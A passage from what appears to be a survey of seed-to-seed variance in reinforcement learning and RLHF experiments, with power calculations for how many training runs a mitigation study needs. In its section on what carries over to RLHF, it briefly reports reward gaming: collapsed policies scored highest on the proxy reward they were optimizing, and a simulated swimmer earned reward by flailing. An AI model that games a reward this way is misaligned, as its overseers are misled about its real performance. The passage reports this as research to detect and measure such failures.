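The widest spreads between repeated runs come from three studies outside RLHF. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent in a group conversation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded answers to arithmetic problems at random. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs, using tests of varying strictness as the reward.

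| Study | Method | Model size | Runs | Spread across runs | Effect claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendi and Bent | GRPO, reward for correct decisions | 8B | 3 | From −7.0 to +11.0 points; standard deviation 9.1 | No reliable difference between the two rewards |
| Mendi and Bent | GRPO, extra reward for relying on the reasoning | 8B | 3 | From +6.3 to +11.0 points; standard deviation 2.4 | As above |
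| Mao and colleagues | Random rewards, model from the end of pretraining | 7B | 16 for each of two sets of responses | Standard deviation at least 1.7 and 2.3 points | Mean gains of 0.6 and 2.9 points |
| Mao and colleagues | Random rewards, model from slightly later | 7B | 16 for each of two sets of responses | Standard deviation at least 16.5 and 7.9 points | Mean gains of 4.5 and 13.7 points |
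| Zheng and colleagues | Programming tests as reward | 7B and 32B | Several seeds | Same trade-off across seeds | Stricter tests give fewer slow programs but more wrong ones |

The standard deviations for the first two studies are calculations from the results they report.

Mendi and Bent tested whether the content of the model's written reasoning influences its decision. They replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length and counted how many decisions changed, then kept the first half of the reasoning and counted again. The gap between the two rates measures how much the retained content matters, apart from the presence of text. Before reinforcement learning, filler changed 40.3% of decisions and half the reasoning changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points.

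After training with a reward for correct decisions, three seeds gave gaps of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points. All three gaps were statistically significant by a test that compares paired outcomes on the same evaluation examples, which accounts for evaluation noise but not differences between seeds. A paper based on only the first or third seed would have reported that the reasoning's content matters, and one based on only the second would have reported the opposite.

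Adding a reward for relying on the reasoning gave gaps of +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3 points in three runs. The average gap is 5.6 points higher than with the plain reward, but the standard error of that difference is 5.4 points. Comparing each of these runs with each of the three plain-reward runs gives nine differences, ranging from −4.7 to +18.0 points. Six favour the extra reward, two favour the plain reward and one is a tie. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the evaluation example, is the right unit for comparing training objectives.

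In the more extreme random-reward experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2. The first came from the end of general pretraining, and the second from soon after the model had started training on more carefully selected data. In each replicate, both checkpoints trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, which were unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

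When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0% accuracy. The mean gain across its 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The gains therefore add up to about 72 points, of which the best run supplied 66.5, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points each on average. Even if those 15 had finished at exactly the same score, the standard deviation would be

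$$\frac{66.5 - 0.4}{\sqrt{16}} \approx 16.5 \text{ points},$$

and the standard error of the mean would be 4.1 points, nearly as large as the mean gain itself. A reader who saw only the best run would badly misjudge what the procedure usually does. (Mao and colleagues study the best run on purpose, because they are asking what training can bring out of a model.)

In another of their experiments, a small change to the prompts greatly changed the spread between runs. They trained a slightly later checkpoint, with an initial accuracy of 20.5%, on questions made of random tokens. When an ordinary mathematics instruction surrounded the tokens, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. Without the instruction, every evaluation of all 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Both conditions used the same kind of model and random rewards, so the spread depends on the particular configuration, and a team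 cannot assume that its mitigation arm varies as much as its baseline.

In other cases, repeated runs differed much less. The three *LODESTAR* runs had a standard deviation of half a point. Zheng and colleagues trained separate policies under six levels of test strictness. Looser tests led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and stricter tests led to more programs with wrong answers. This trade-off persisted across seeds at both 7B and 32B. The share of hard problems solved late in training was nearly the same at all six levels. Since these were separate runs with different rewards, large seed effects on the solve rate would probably have been visible.

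The average solve rate can stay steady while the set of problems solved changes. Zheng and colleagues blended the weights of two of their policies in varying proportions. The solve rate stayed nearly flat over a wide range, but 47.2% of the hard problems were solved at some blends and not at others.

Some studies may have found wider spreads than others because their rewards controlled the measured quantity less tightly. Zheng and colleagues rewarded and measured the same thing, passing tests. The plain reward in *Why2Speak* left the model free to rely on its reasoning or not, and the random rewards left models free to do almost anything. This is a conjecture from a handful of studies, but if it is right, it is a problem for research on mitigations. RLHF does not train directly on the gold reward or the human win rate, so they could vary a good deal more between runs than the proxy reward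 in a team's training curves.

### Does the spread shrink with model size?

If variation between seeds shrank as models grew, teams working with large models could use fewer runs. The cleanest test varies only model size, and the reward models of Huang and colleagues come close to that. The table gives means and standard deviations over four seeds. The news articles are a harder test because the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts.

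| Reward model size | Accuracy on Reddit posts | Accuracy on news articles | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 62.7% ± 1.3 | 1.66 ± 0.09 |
| 2.8B | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 66.5% ± 1.0 | 1.36 ± 0.21 |
| 6.9B | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 68.6% ± 0.3 | 1.91 ± 0.08 |

The spread between seeds rises with size on Reddit posts, falls with size on news articles, and shows no trend in the scale of the scores. With four runs in each group, one standard deviation must be at least about 3.9 times the other for a conventional test to detect a difference. Only the fall from 1.3 to 0.3 points on news articles exceeds that ratio, and only barely. It may well be due to chance, since it is the most striking of several comparisons.

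Policies trained against larger reward models were no more consistent than those trained against smaller ones. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the standard deviation of the win rate was 3.4 to 3.7 points with 7-million-parameter reward models and 3.2 to 3.5 points with 1.3-billion-parameter ones. Eisenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger reward models with the same pretraining agreed less often about the best response.

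Collapsed runs are the best argument for larger models. Huang and colleagues report overoptimization at 1B but not at 2.8B or 6.9B. Two of the twelve runs collapsed, both at 1B, which would happen 9% of the time if collapse had nothing to do with size. But the 1B policies also learned from worse reward models. These agreed with the GPT-3.5 judge on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing, while the larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%. The collapses may therefore have more to do with poor reward models than with small policies. All sizes also used the same learning rate, which might suit some better than others.

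The two OLMo-2 checkpoints have the same number of parameters, but the one with slightly more training varied far more between runs when trained with random rewards. The extra training had apparently given it abilities that a run could bring out by chance. This is one reason to doubt that results become more predictable as models become more capable.

Larger models may still vary less between seeds, particularly in how often runs collapse outright, but these results give no basis for assuming that a 70-billion-parameter model needs fewer seeds than a 1-billion-parameter one.

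### What three or four runs cannot show

Most of the standard deviations above are very rough estimates because they come from only three to five runs. If scores are normally distributed with true standard deviation $\sigma$, and $s$ is the estimate from $n$ runs, then $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ whose endpoints are multiples of $s$.

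| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 $s$ | 6.3 $s$ |
| 4 | 0.57 $s$ | 3.7 $s$ |
| 8 | 0.66 $s$ | 2.0 $s$ |
| 16 | 0.74 $s$ | 1.5 $s$ |

The half-point spread of the *LODESTAR* runs is therefore compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.3 to 3.4 points. The upper end is as large as the PPO figures reported by Coste and colleagues. About 22% of three-run studies would underestimate the standard deviation by more than half, so some methods will appear stable only by chance.

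Comparing the spread of two arms is harder still. In *Why2Speak*, the runs with the plain reward had a standard deviation 3.8 times that of the runs with the extra reward. This isn't enough to conclude that the extra reward stabilizes training, because with three runs per arm the ratio would have to exceed 6.2 to be statistically significant in a conventional test. If the two rewards were equally variable, a ratio of 3.8 or more in either direction would occur about 13% of the time.

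The interval also depends on the results being normally distributed, which they are not when some runs collapse. If a configuration collapses in one run out of four on average, three runs will include no collapse 42% of the time, and eight runs will include none 10% of the time. The jump to 80.0% appeared in one run out of sixteen. At that rate, three runs would include no such jump 82% of the time, and eight runs would include none 60% of the time.

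Seeing a collapse also doesn't establish how often collapses occur. At 1B, two of four runs collapsed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7% and 93%. A team that repeated the 1B configuration three times could reasonably expect anywhere from zero to three good policies.

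## What deep reinforcement learning research found about seeds

Deep reinforcement learning researchers, who train neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots, had to deal with seed variation before RLHF became a standard way to train language models. Their training runs usually cost much less than RLHF runs, so some teams could repeat one configuration a hundred times or more and count how often a comparison of three or five runs gives the wrong answer.

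### Identical runs that looked different

Much of the early work used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward mainly for moving forward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained it ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The two curves looked like they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large when both groups come from the same distribution, as these did.

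Both numbers are averages over the whole training curve, not results from a single test of final scores. With five runs per group, a t of −9.09 would have a p-value below 0.001 in either common version of the test, so Henderson and colleagues presumably averaged t and p separately. The points on a curve are also not independent, since a run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead a little later. The 0.0016 therefore can't be read as the chance of getting such a split.

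Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and with a test that has a 5% false positive rate, about six of these splits would be significant on average. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can differ greatly because of the seed alone, but one split cannot show how often that happens.

*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, reported a similar split. It raised the concern that a team could make a baseline look worse, or its own algorithm look better, just by varying the seed. Several codebases included a search for the best seed.

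Five runs were also too few to confirm some large differences. On a simulated walking task, one algorithm (ACKTR) scored 44% higher than another (DDPG), but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

Henderson and colleagues also ran three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same network and settings. The average scores over five runs were 1,939, 834 and 205. More seeds would not remove a difference like this, because every run of an implementation uses the same code. A team that copies a baseline score from another paper, or runs the baseline in different software, may mistake a difference in software for a difference between methods.

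### How often five runs mislead

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah as if they came from different algorithms. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

To estimate how often this happens, they took 42 runs of one configuration, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. Because both groups came from the same configuration, any significant result was a false positive. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave false positives slightly more than 5% of the time. A test that used bootstrap confidence intervals gave them about 10% of the time.

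The bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole population. It draws new samples of the same size from them with replacement, averages each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those averages as the interval. With three runs, the chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%. That is more than the 2.5% the method cuts off at each end, so the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If scores are symmetric around their true mean, all three runs fall on the same side of that mean 25% of the time, and the nominal 95% interval then misses it.

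Small studies also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its parameters. With five runs of each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.10). If the true difference were as large as the observed one, a test with five runs of each version would miss it 51% of the time. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

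A pilot study can help a team choose the number of runs, but a small pilot often underestimates the standard deviation. Colas and colleagues give an example in which a plausible underestimate from five pilot runs would lead a team to plan 7 runs per arm when it needed 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most studies do in total.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) then compared six tests, using simulated scores and 192 real runs each of the algorithms SAC and TD3. The table gives the power of Welch's test when scores are normally distributed and both arms have the same seed standard deviation.

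| True difference, in seed standard deviations | 3 runs per arm | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 | 12% | 27% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 37% | 77% | 99% | over 99% |

For a difference of half a standard deviation, 50 runs per arm gave only 69% power, and 100 gave 94%. SAC and TD3 differed by 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues estimate that 10 to 15 runs per arm would give 80% power to detect this difference. That looks optimistic, because in their own table ten runs give only 55% power for a slightly larger difference.

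They recommend Welch's test, with a significance threshold stricter than 5% when scores may not be normal, and advise against the bootstrap test below 50 runs. Rank-based tests are often used for non-normal data, but they performed badly when one arm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric, with a false positive rate that rose as the number of runs grew.

### Rankings that changed with 100 runs

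Later benchmarks combined many games into one score. Atari 100k gives an algorithm 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. They then average the runs for each game and usually report the median across games. Most papers used three or five runs per game.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew small sets of these runs to see what median scores a typical paper could have reported. The medians varied enough to cast doubt on two published rankings.

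An algorithm called OTR had a higher published median score than one called DER, each from five runs, but the 100 runs suggest that DER may be better. DER also appears to be better than CURL, although CURL's published score was higher. CURL's score was the maximum over several evaluations, whereas the more usual method averages scores from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published result. CURL's paper used 20 runs, the most of the five papers, so a lack of seeds was not the main problem.

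Noise also biases the median, so averaging the medians from many five-run studies would not give the true median. For SPR, the strongest of the five algorithms, the expected median was 0.03 higher with five runs than with 100. That is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over the next algorithm, DrQ. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reliable medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took about 100.

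The problem also appeared outside Atari. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 procedurally generated games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance that a run of a new algorithm would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. For several claimed improvements, the chance was only 50 to 70%, and for one it was 40 to 50%.

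### The interquartile mean, stratified intervals and performance profiles

Agarwal and colleagues proposed three tools for studies that can afford only a few runs. The interquartile mean puts the scores from every game and run into one list, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an algorithm gets these scores in two runs on four games:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
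| A | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.8 | 9.0 |

The ordinary mean of the eight scores is 1.55, although seven of them are 1.0 or less. The interquartile mean drops 0.0 and 0.2 at the bottom and 1.0 and 9.0 at the top, which leaves

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8}{4} = 0.55.$$

If the lucky run on game D had scored 1.2 instead of 9.0, the mean would fall to about 0.58 and the interquartile mean would not change. The median also resists outliers, but it depends on only one or two games in the middle of the ranking, so estimating it precisely takes more runs. An algorithm could score zero on almost half the games without changing its median.

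A stratified bootstrap interval shows how uncertain the interquartile mean is. To compute it, researchers resample the runs separately within each game, so that every game keeps the same weight, and recalculate the interquartile mean thousands of times. On Atari 100k, these intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. This is compatible with the advice of Colas and colleagues, who were resampling runs on a single task, whereas ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores to resample.

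A performance profile replaces the single summary number with a curve. With $N$ runs on each of $M$ games, and $x_{m,n}$ as the score of run $n$ on game $m$, its height at a score $\tau$ is the share of all scores above $\tau$:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau].$$

In the example, the profile is 50% at $\tau = 0.55$ and 12.5% at $\tau = 1$, since only one score in eight is above 1. An algorithm whose curve lies above another's everywhere does better at every level of score. More often the curves cross, and the ranking then depends on which summary number the researchers choose.

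### Three seeds and twenty in 2026

The newest of these studies, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), introduces a benchmark for reinforcement learning under safety limits. The benchmark runs its physics on a GPU, which makes its simulations much faster than those in the earlier studies. On one task, PPO finishes a run of 500 million steps in 13 minutes. The researchers trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 seeds each, for a total of 1,280 runs.

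With three seeds, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of training, so it was unclear how the algorithms ranked. On average, the half-width of the 95% interval for the final score was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

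On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree more closely than the full set. If scores were normal, a conventional three-run interval would be narrower than a 20-run one only about 3 or 4% of the time, and these figures are averages over eight algorithms and two measures, which should make it rarer still. Occasional failed runs that did not occur among the first three seeds are therefore a more likely explanation than ordinary variation.

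Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for most of their results because the confidence intervals narrowed only slowly after five. That choice is reasonable when algorithms differ by a large fraction of their scores. However, going from five runs to 20 shortens a conventional confidence interval by about 62% if the standard deviation stays the same, and detecting a gain of a few percent requires that precision.

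Tuning could also matter more than the seed. One PPO setting limits how much each update changes the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three algorithms on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a competitor, FOCOPS. Extra seeds at 0.3 would have made the reward estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

It is less clear whether reporting habits across the field have improved. Agarwal and colleagues plotted the number of runs in well-known papers and found that five or fewer became common once researchers moved to large collections of Atari games. In 2021 they described 3 to 10 runs as typical. They noted that the checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had begun asking whether papers report error bars, though a paper with only three runs can still report them. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*,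 still saw misleading or unsupported claims despite many calls for better practice. All of this is weak evidence about the trend, because it comes from critics' assessments and selected examples rather than a count over a representative sample of papers.

### When enough runs cost too much

Jordan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the amount of computation experiments require. Agarwal and colleagues report that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days under the standard protocol, so 100 runs per game would take over 20,000. Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking often requires too much computation to be feasible, and they argue for using another kind of experiment alongside it.

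*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes demonstrations from scientific studies. A demonstration shows what a system can do, and one impressive run may be enough. A scientific study tests a claim about how an algorithm behaves, which requires many runs because each run produces a different agent. The paper compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to one rat, whose behavior in a maze would not be enough to describe the abilities of the subspecies.

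They also warn against dropping the worst runs. Animal researchers sometimes exclude poor performers because particular genes are known to cause failure on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely have a comparable reason.

Patterson and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms in two stages. A team first runs each candidate setting several times and checks that the best setting is not at the edge of the range it searched. The team then runs the experiment with the chosen settings.

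### What carries over to RLHF

The power table carries over directly if scores are roughly normal, because power depends only on the number of runs and the size of the difference relative to the seed standard deviation. In the five-run comparison of DDPG versions on HalfCheetah, the standard deviations were 20 to 38% of the mean, but the two versions differed by about 1.2 standard deviations. In the PPO experiments of Coste and colleagues, the win rate had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a 2-point gain from a mitigation would be only 0.6 standard deviations. Detecting that gain would take more runs than detecting the HalfCheetah difference, even though RLHF win rates look much less noisy than HalfCheetah scores.

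*What Broke & Why* applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning on language models. At its measured standard deviation of about 5 points, a study would need 16 runs per arm to detect a 5-point gain and about 99 to detect a 2-point gain.

The lessons about software, tuning and evaluation also apply to RLHF. A team that reports the peak gold reward for its mitigation and the final gold reward for the baseline repeats the mistake in the comparison of CURL with DER. The bias could be large, because the gold reward often falls after its peak.

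Early training failures should be less common in RLHF than in benchmarks such as HalfCheetah. A HalfCheetah agent begins with random weights and has to discover by chance how to run, and some agents never do. An RLHF policy can already write reasonable responses when training begins, and the KL penalty discourages large changes to it. But overoptimization develops later, so a number of seeds that is enough for short training may be too small for long training or a weak KL penalty.

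Failures can also be harder to notice in RLHF. An agent that never learns to run gets a low reward, but the two RLHF runs that collapsed in Huang and colleagues' study scored higher than the others on the quantity PPO maximizes. Henderson and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem on a simulated swimming task, where an agent could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. They recommended showing videos of what the agents had learned, and the equivalent in RLHF is to read responses from every run.

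The learned reward model adds variation that most of this earlier work did not have to consider, because an Atari game scores every run by the same rules. A team that follows *CRAX* in using ten seeds therefore also has to train more than one reward model.

Mitigation studies also have far fewer tasks. Ten runs on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k give 260 scores, but ten RLHF runs on one preference dataset give only ten. With only one task, the stratified bootstrap becomes an ordinary bootstrap of ten runs, with the high error rates that Colas and colleagues found. Treating each prompt as a separate game would not solve this, because Atari researchers train a new agent for every game, while a single RLHF policy answers every prompt.

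The interquartile mean can be misleading when there is only one task. Suppose eight runs of a mitigation reach win rates of 15, 15, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58 and 60%. The mean is about 46%, but the interquartile mean is 55.5% because it discards both collapsed runs. On Atari, the lowest quarter of scores comes largely from games the algorithm plays badly, but in this example it consists entirely of failures the mitigation was supposed to prevent. A performance profile is safer because it would show that a quarter of the runs ended at 15%.

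The difference in compute per run is the hardest to work around. Tomilin and colleagues could use 20 seeds because they had reduced the compute each run needed, but an RLHF run has to generate large amounts of text from a language model. A team can do many runs with a small policy and only a few at the size it cares about. However, existing measurements show no consistent relationship between model size and seed variation, so the small runs give only a rough idea of how much the large ones vary. A single full-size run can still demonstrate, in Patterson and colleagues' sense, that a policy trained with the mitigation can turn out well.

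## Choosing how many runs to do

No fixed number of runs suits every study. Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend one and instead suggested power analysis, which calculates how many runs a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. The calculation requires the standard deviation across seeds, the smallest gain worth detecting, and the error rates the team will accept.

### The power formula

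Suppose that each arm gets $n$ independent runs and that both arms have seed standard deviation $s$. Each arm's mean then has variance $s^2/n$, and the difference between the two means has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

At the 5% significance level, the team announces an effect when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is $\Delta$, the measured difference varies around $\Delta$ instead of zero. A normal variable has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, so for 80% power $\Delta$ must be at least $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$ standard errors. In general,

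$$\Delta = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\, s\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2s^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

In the example of 62% against 60%, $s$ and $\Delta$ are both 2 points, so the team needs 16 runs per arm, or 32 trained policies. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which is typical of Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, it needs 46 runs per arm.

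Because the formula squares the effect, halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used this formula for the figures of 16 and 99 runs quoted above, and the same calculation gives 44 runs for a 3-point gain. The standard deviation of 5 points comes from one practitioner's experiments on one or a few GPUs, with rewards that a program can check, so an RLHF team can reuse the formula but not the numbers. One caption in the book describes a 5-point gain as defensible with three seeds, but the table above it, consistent with the formula, lists such a gain as only "suggestive" with three and defensible with 16.

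The value of $s$ has to come from separate runs of one configuration. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints within a run or the sampling error of the evaluation instead, since neither measures how much results vary between runs.

Evaluation noise does add to the spread between measured scores, however. With the earlier figure of 49 points for a single win or loss, scoring each policy on 500 prompts adds a variance of about 4.8 to the 4 that comes from training. The 16 runs become 35. With 2,400 prompts per policy the number is 20, so extra prompts are often the cheapest way to save runs. (If both arms answer the same prompts, part of this noise cancels and the saving is smaller.)

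Using more prompts cannot replace doing more training runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question lowered the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%, but that figure applies to comparing particular finished models, not training methods.

Verma also proposes lowering the training variance. In his experiments, an arm with weights stored in 4 bits had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit arm, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. But if each arm had only three runs, their standard deviations would differ by a factor of three or more 20% of the time even if the true spread were the same in both. A change that reduces training variance might also alter how the policy overoptimizes, which is what a mitigation study is meant to measure.

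The factor of 15.7 depends on the error rates. For 90% power it is 21.0, and the example needs 22 runs instead of 16. If a team compares four mitigations with the baseline and divides the 5% significance level among the four tests, as Colas and colleagues recommend, the factor is 22.3 and each arm needs 23 runs. A one-sided test, which can detect only improvements, lowers the factor to 12.4, but a two-sided test is usually better because mitigations can do harm. Colas and colleagues used one-sided calculations in their 2018 paper, so their figure of 17 runs for an effect of 0.9 standard deviations would be 21 with a two-sided test.

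The team should choose $\Delta$ by deciding what gain would matter in practice, not by copying the gain from a pilot. Colas and colleagues planned their comparison of two DDPG versions around the difference of 1,382 they saw in five runs of each. The standard error of that difference was about 745, so the true difference could easily have been half as large, which would have required four times as many runs. Their ten new runs per version gave a larger difference, 1,633, but a team whose pilot overstates the gain will plan too few runs.

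### When the number of runs is small

The formula treats $s$ as known, but in practice the team estimates it from the runs it is comparing. A t-test accounts for this by requiring a larger difference. With three runs per arm, the difference must exceed 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table gives the minimum detectable effect at 80% power, first in seed standard deviations and then in points of win rate.

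| Runs per arm | Normal formula | t-test | t-test, $s$ = 2 points | t-test, $s$ = 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 $s$ | 3.1 $s$ | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 1.8 $s$ | 2.0 $s$ | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 1.4 $s$ | 1.5 $s$ | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 0.99 $s$ | 1.02 $s$ | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 32 | 0.70 $s$ | 0.71 $s$ | 1.4 | 2.4 |

With three runs per arm, a study can reliably detect only effects of about three standard deviations. To be detected reliably, a mitigation would have to raise the win rate from 60% to about 66% in the original example, or to about 70% at the spread Coste and colleagues found. With larger samples, the correction adds about one run per arm, so the example needs 17 runs per arm instead of 16.

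Colas and colleagues write that the difference between SAC and TD3, 0.93 standard deviations, would have to be three to four times larger for five runs to detect it. The calculation above gives a factor of slightly more than two, which is consistent with their power table.

A team whose budget fixes the number of runs can read the table from left to right. If it can do five runs per arm and expects a gain of 2 points, it knows before it starts that the study will probably miss the gain. It can then shorten the training, use a smaller policy or test fewer mitigations.

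None of this applies when a mitigation mainly prevents collapses. The outcome of each run is then closer to binary, and the team has to compare two failure rates. If 25% of baseline runs collapse and the mitigation lowers that to 5%, detecting the change takes roughly 50 runs per arm. Detecting a drop from 50% to 10% takes about 20 per arm.

### Estimating the spread from a pilot

A team with no estimate of $s$ can get one from a pilot study that repeats one configuration several times. The required number of runs depends on $s^2$, so a percentage error in the estimate leads to a larger percentage error in the number of runs. The table is for a team whose pilot gave $s = 2$ points and that wants to detect a gain of 2 points.

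| Pilot runs | 95% interval for the true value, as a multiple of the estimate | Runs per arm across that interval | Runs per arm with a safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 5 to about 620 | 71 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 6 to 130 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 8 to 53 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 10 to 34 | 22 |

A three-run pilot barely narrows down the number of runs needed. Even with the 20 pilot runs that Colas and colleagues recommend, the upper end of the interval is more than three times the lower end. This uncertainty comes mostly from scatter in the estimates rather than bias, since a five-run estimate of the standard deviation is on average only 6% too low. If a three-run pilot gave half the true value, a team that trusted it would plan about four runs per arm instead of the 16 it needed, and would have roughly a one in five chance of detecting the gain.

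*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises adding a margin for this uncertainty. One way, used in the last column, is to replace the estimated standard deviation with an upper limit that exceeds the true value in 80% of pilots. This limit is 2.1 times the estimate after three runs and 1.2 times after 20, so a longer pilot partly makes up for its extra runs by reducing the number needed in the main experiment.

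*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) is unusually explicit about how little a small pilot shows. It reports three runs of one fine-tuning configuration of a 35-billion-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a 95% interval for that standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Those counts match the formula at 90% power. Applying the same formula to both ends of the interval gives a range of 3 to about 400 runs per arm for the 6.3-point effect.

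The spread also depended on the measure. In all three runs the model wrote 100% of its reasoning in Greek, so three runs may be plenty for a claim about the language of the reasoning but far too few for a claim about the score. An RLHF team that reports both a win rate and a response length needs a separate estimate of $s$ for each.

With two runs, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between runs extends from 0.45 to 32 times the estimate. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) used the variance between two control runs to estimate its minimum detectable effect at about 0.03, and it bases no claim on a smaller difference. This is better than only resampling test problems, which leaves out the variation between runs. But if the two control runs happened to give similar results, the true minimum detectable effect could be several times larger.

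Pilot runs can count towards the final total, provided that the team uses only their spread, not the gain they show, to decide how many more runs to do. If the pilot includes both arms and they vary about equally, the team can pool the two estimates of spread. Five runs of each arm then give almost as good an estimate as nine runs of one arm.

### Dividing the runs among reward models

So far every run has had its own reward model. If a team repeats only the policy training, the formula no longer applies. With the earlier split of 1.6 points from the reward model and 1.2 from the policy run, and negligible evaluation noise, six policy runs in one arm can give four different standard errors:

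| Reward models | Policy runs on each | Standard error of the arm's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $\sqrt{2.56 + 1.44/6} = 1.67$ points |
| 2 | 3 | 1.23 points |
| 3 | 2 | 1.05 points |
| 6 | 1 | $\sqrt{(2.56 + 1.44)/6} = 0.82$ points |

Every row has the same number of policy runs, but the last design is twice as precise as the first. If the two arms use different reward models, the normal formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 6.6 points with one reward model per arm and 3.2 points with six.

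Training five more reward models costs something, so a second policy run on each can sometimes be the better purchase. For a fixed budget, the best number of policy runs per reward model is about

$$P = \frac{s_{\text{policy}}}{s_{\text{RM}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{RM}}}{c_{\text{policy}}}},$$

where $c_{\text{RM}}$ and $c_{\text{policy}}$ are the costs of training one reward model and one policy. With the values of the example, a second policy run per reward model pays only if a reward model costs more than about 3.6 times as much as a policy run. Reward model training is usually short, so one policy run per reward model will often be the best choice. The calculation would change if every new reward model also needed new human labels.

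### Sharing reward models between the arms

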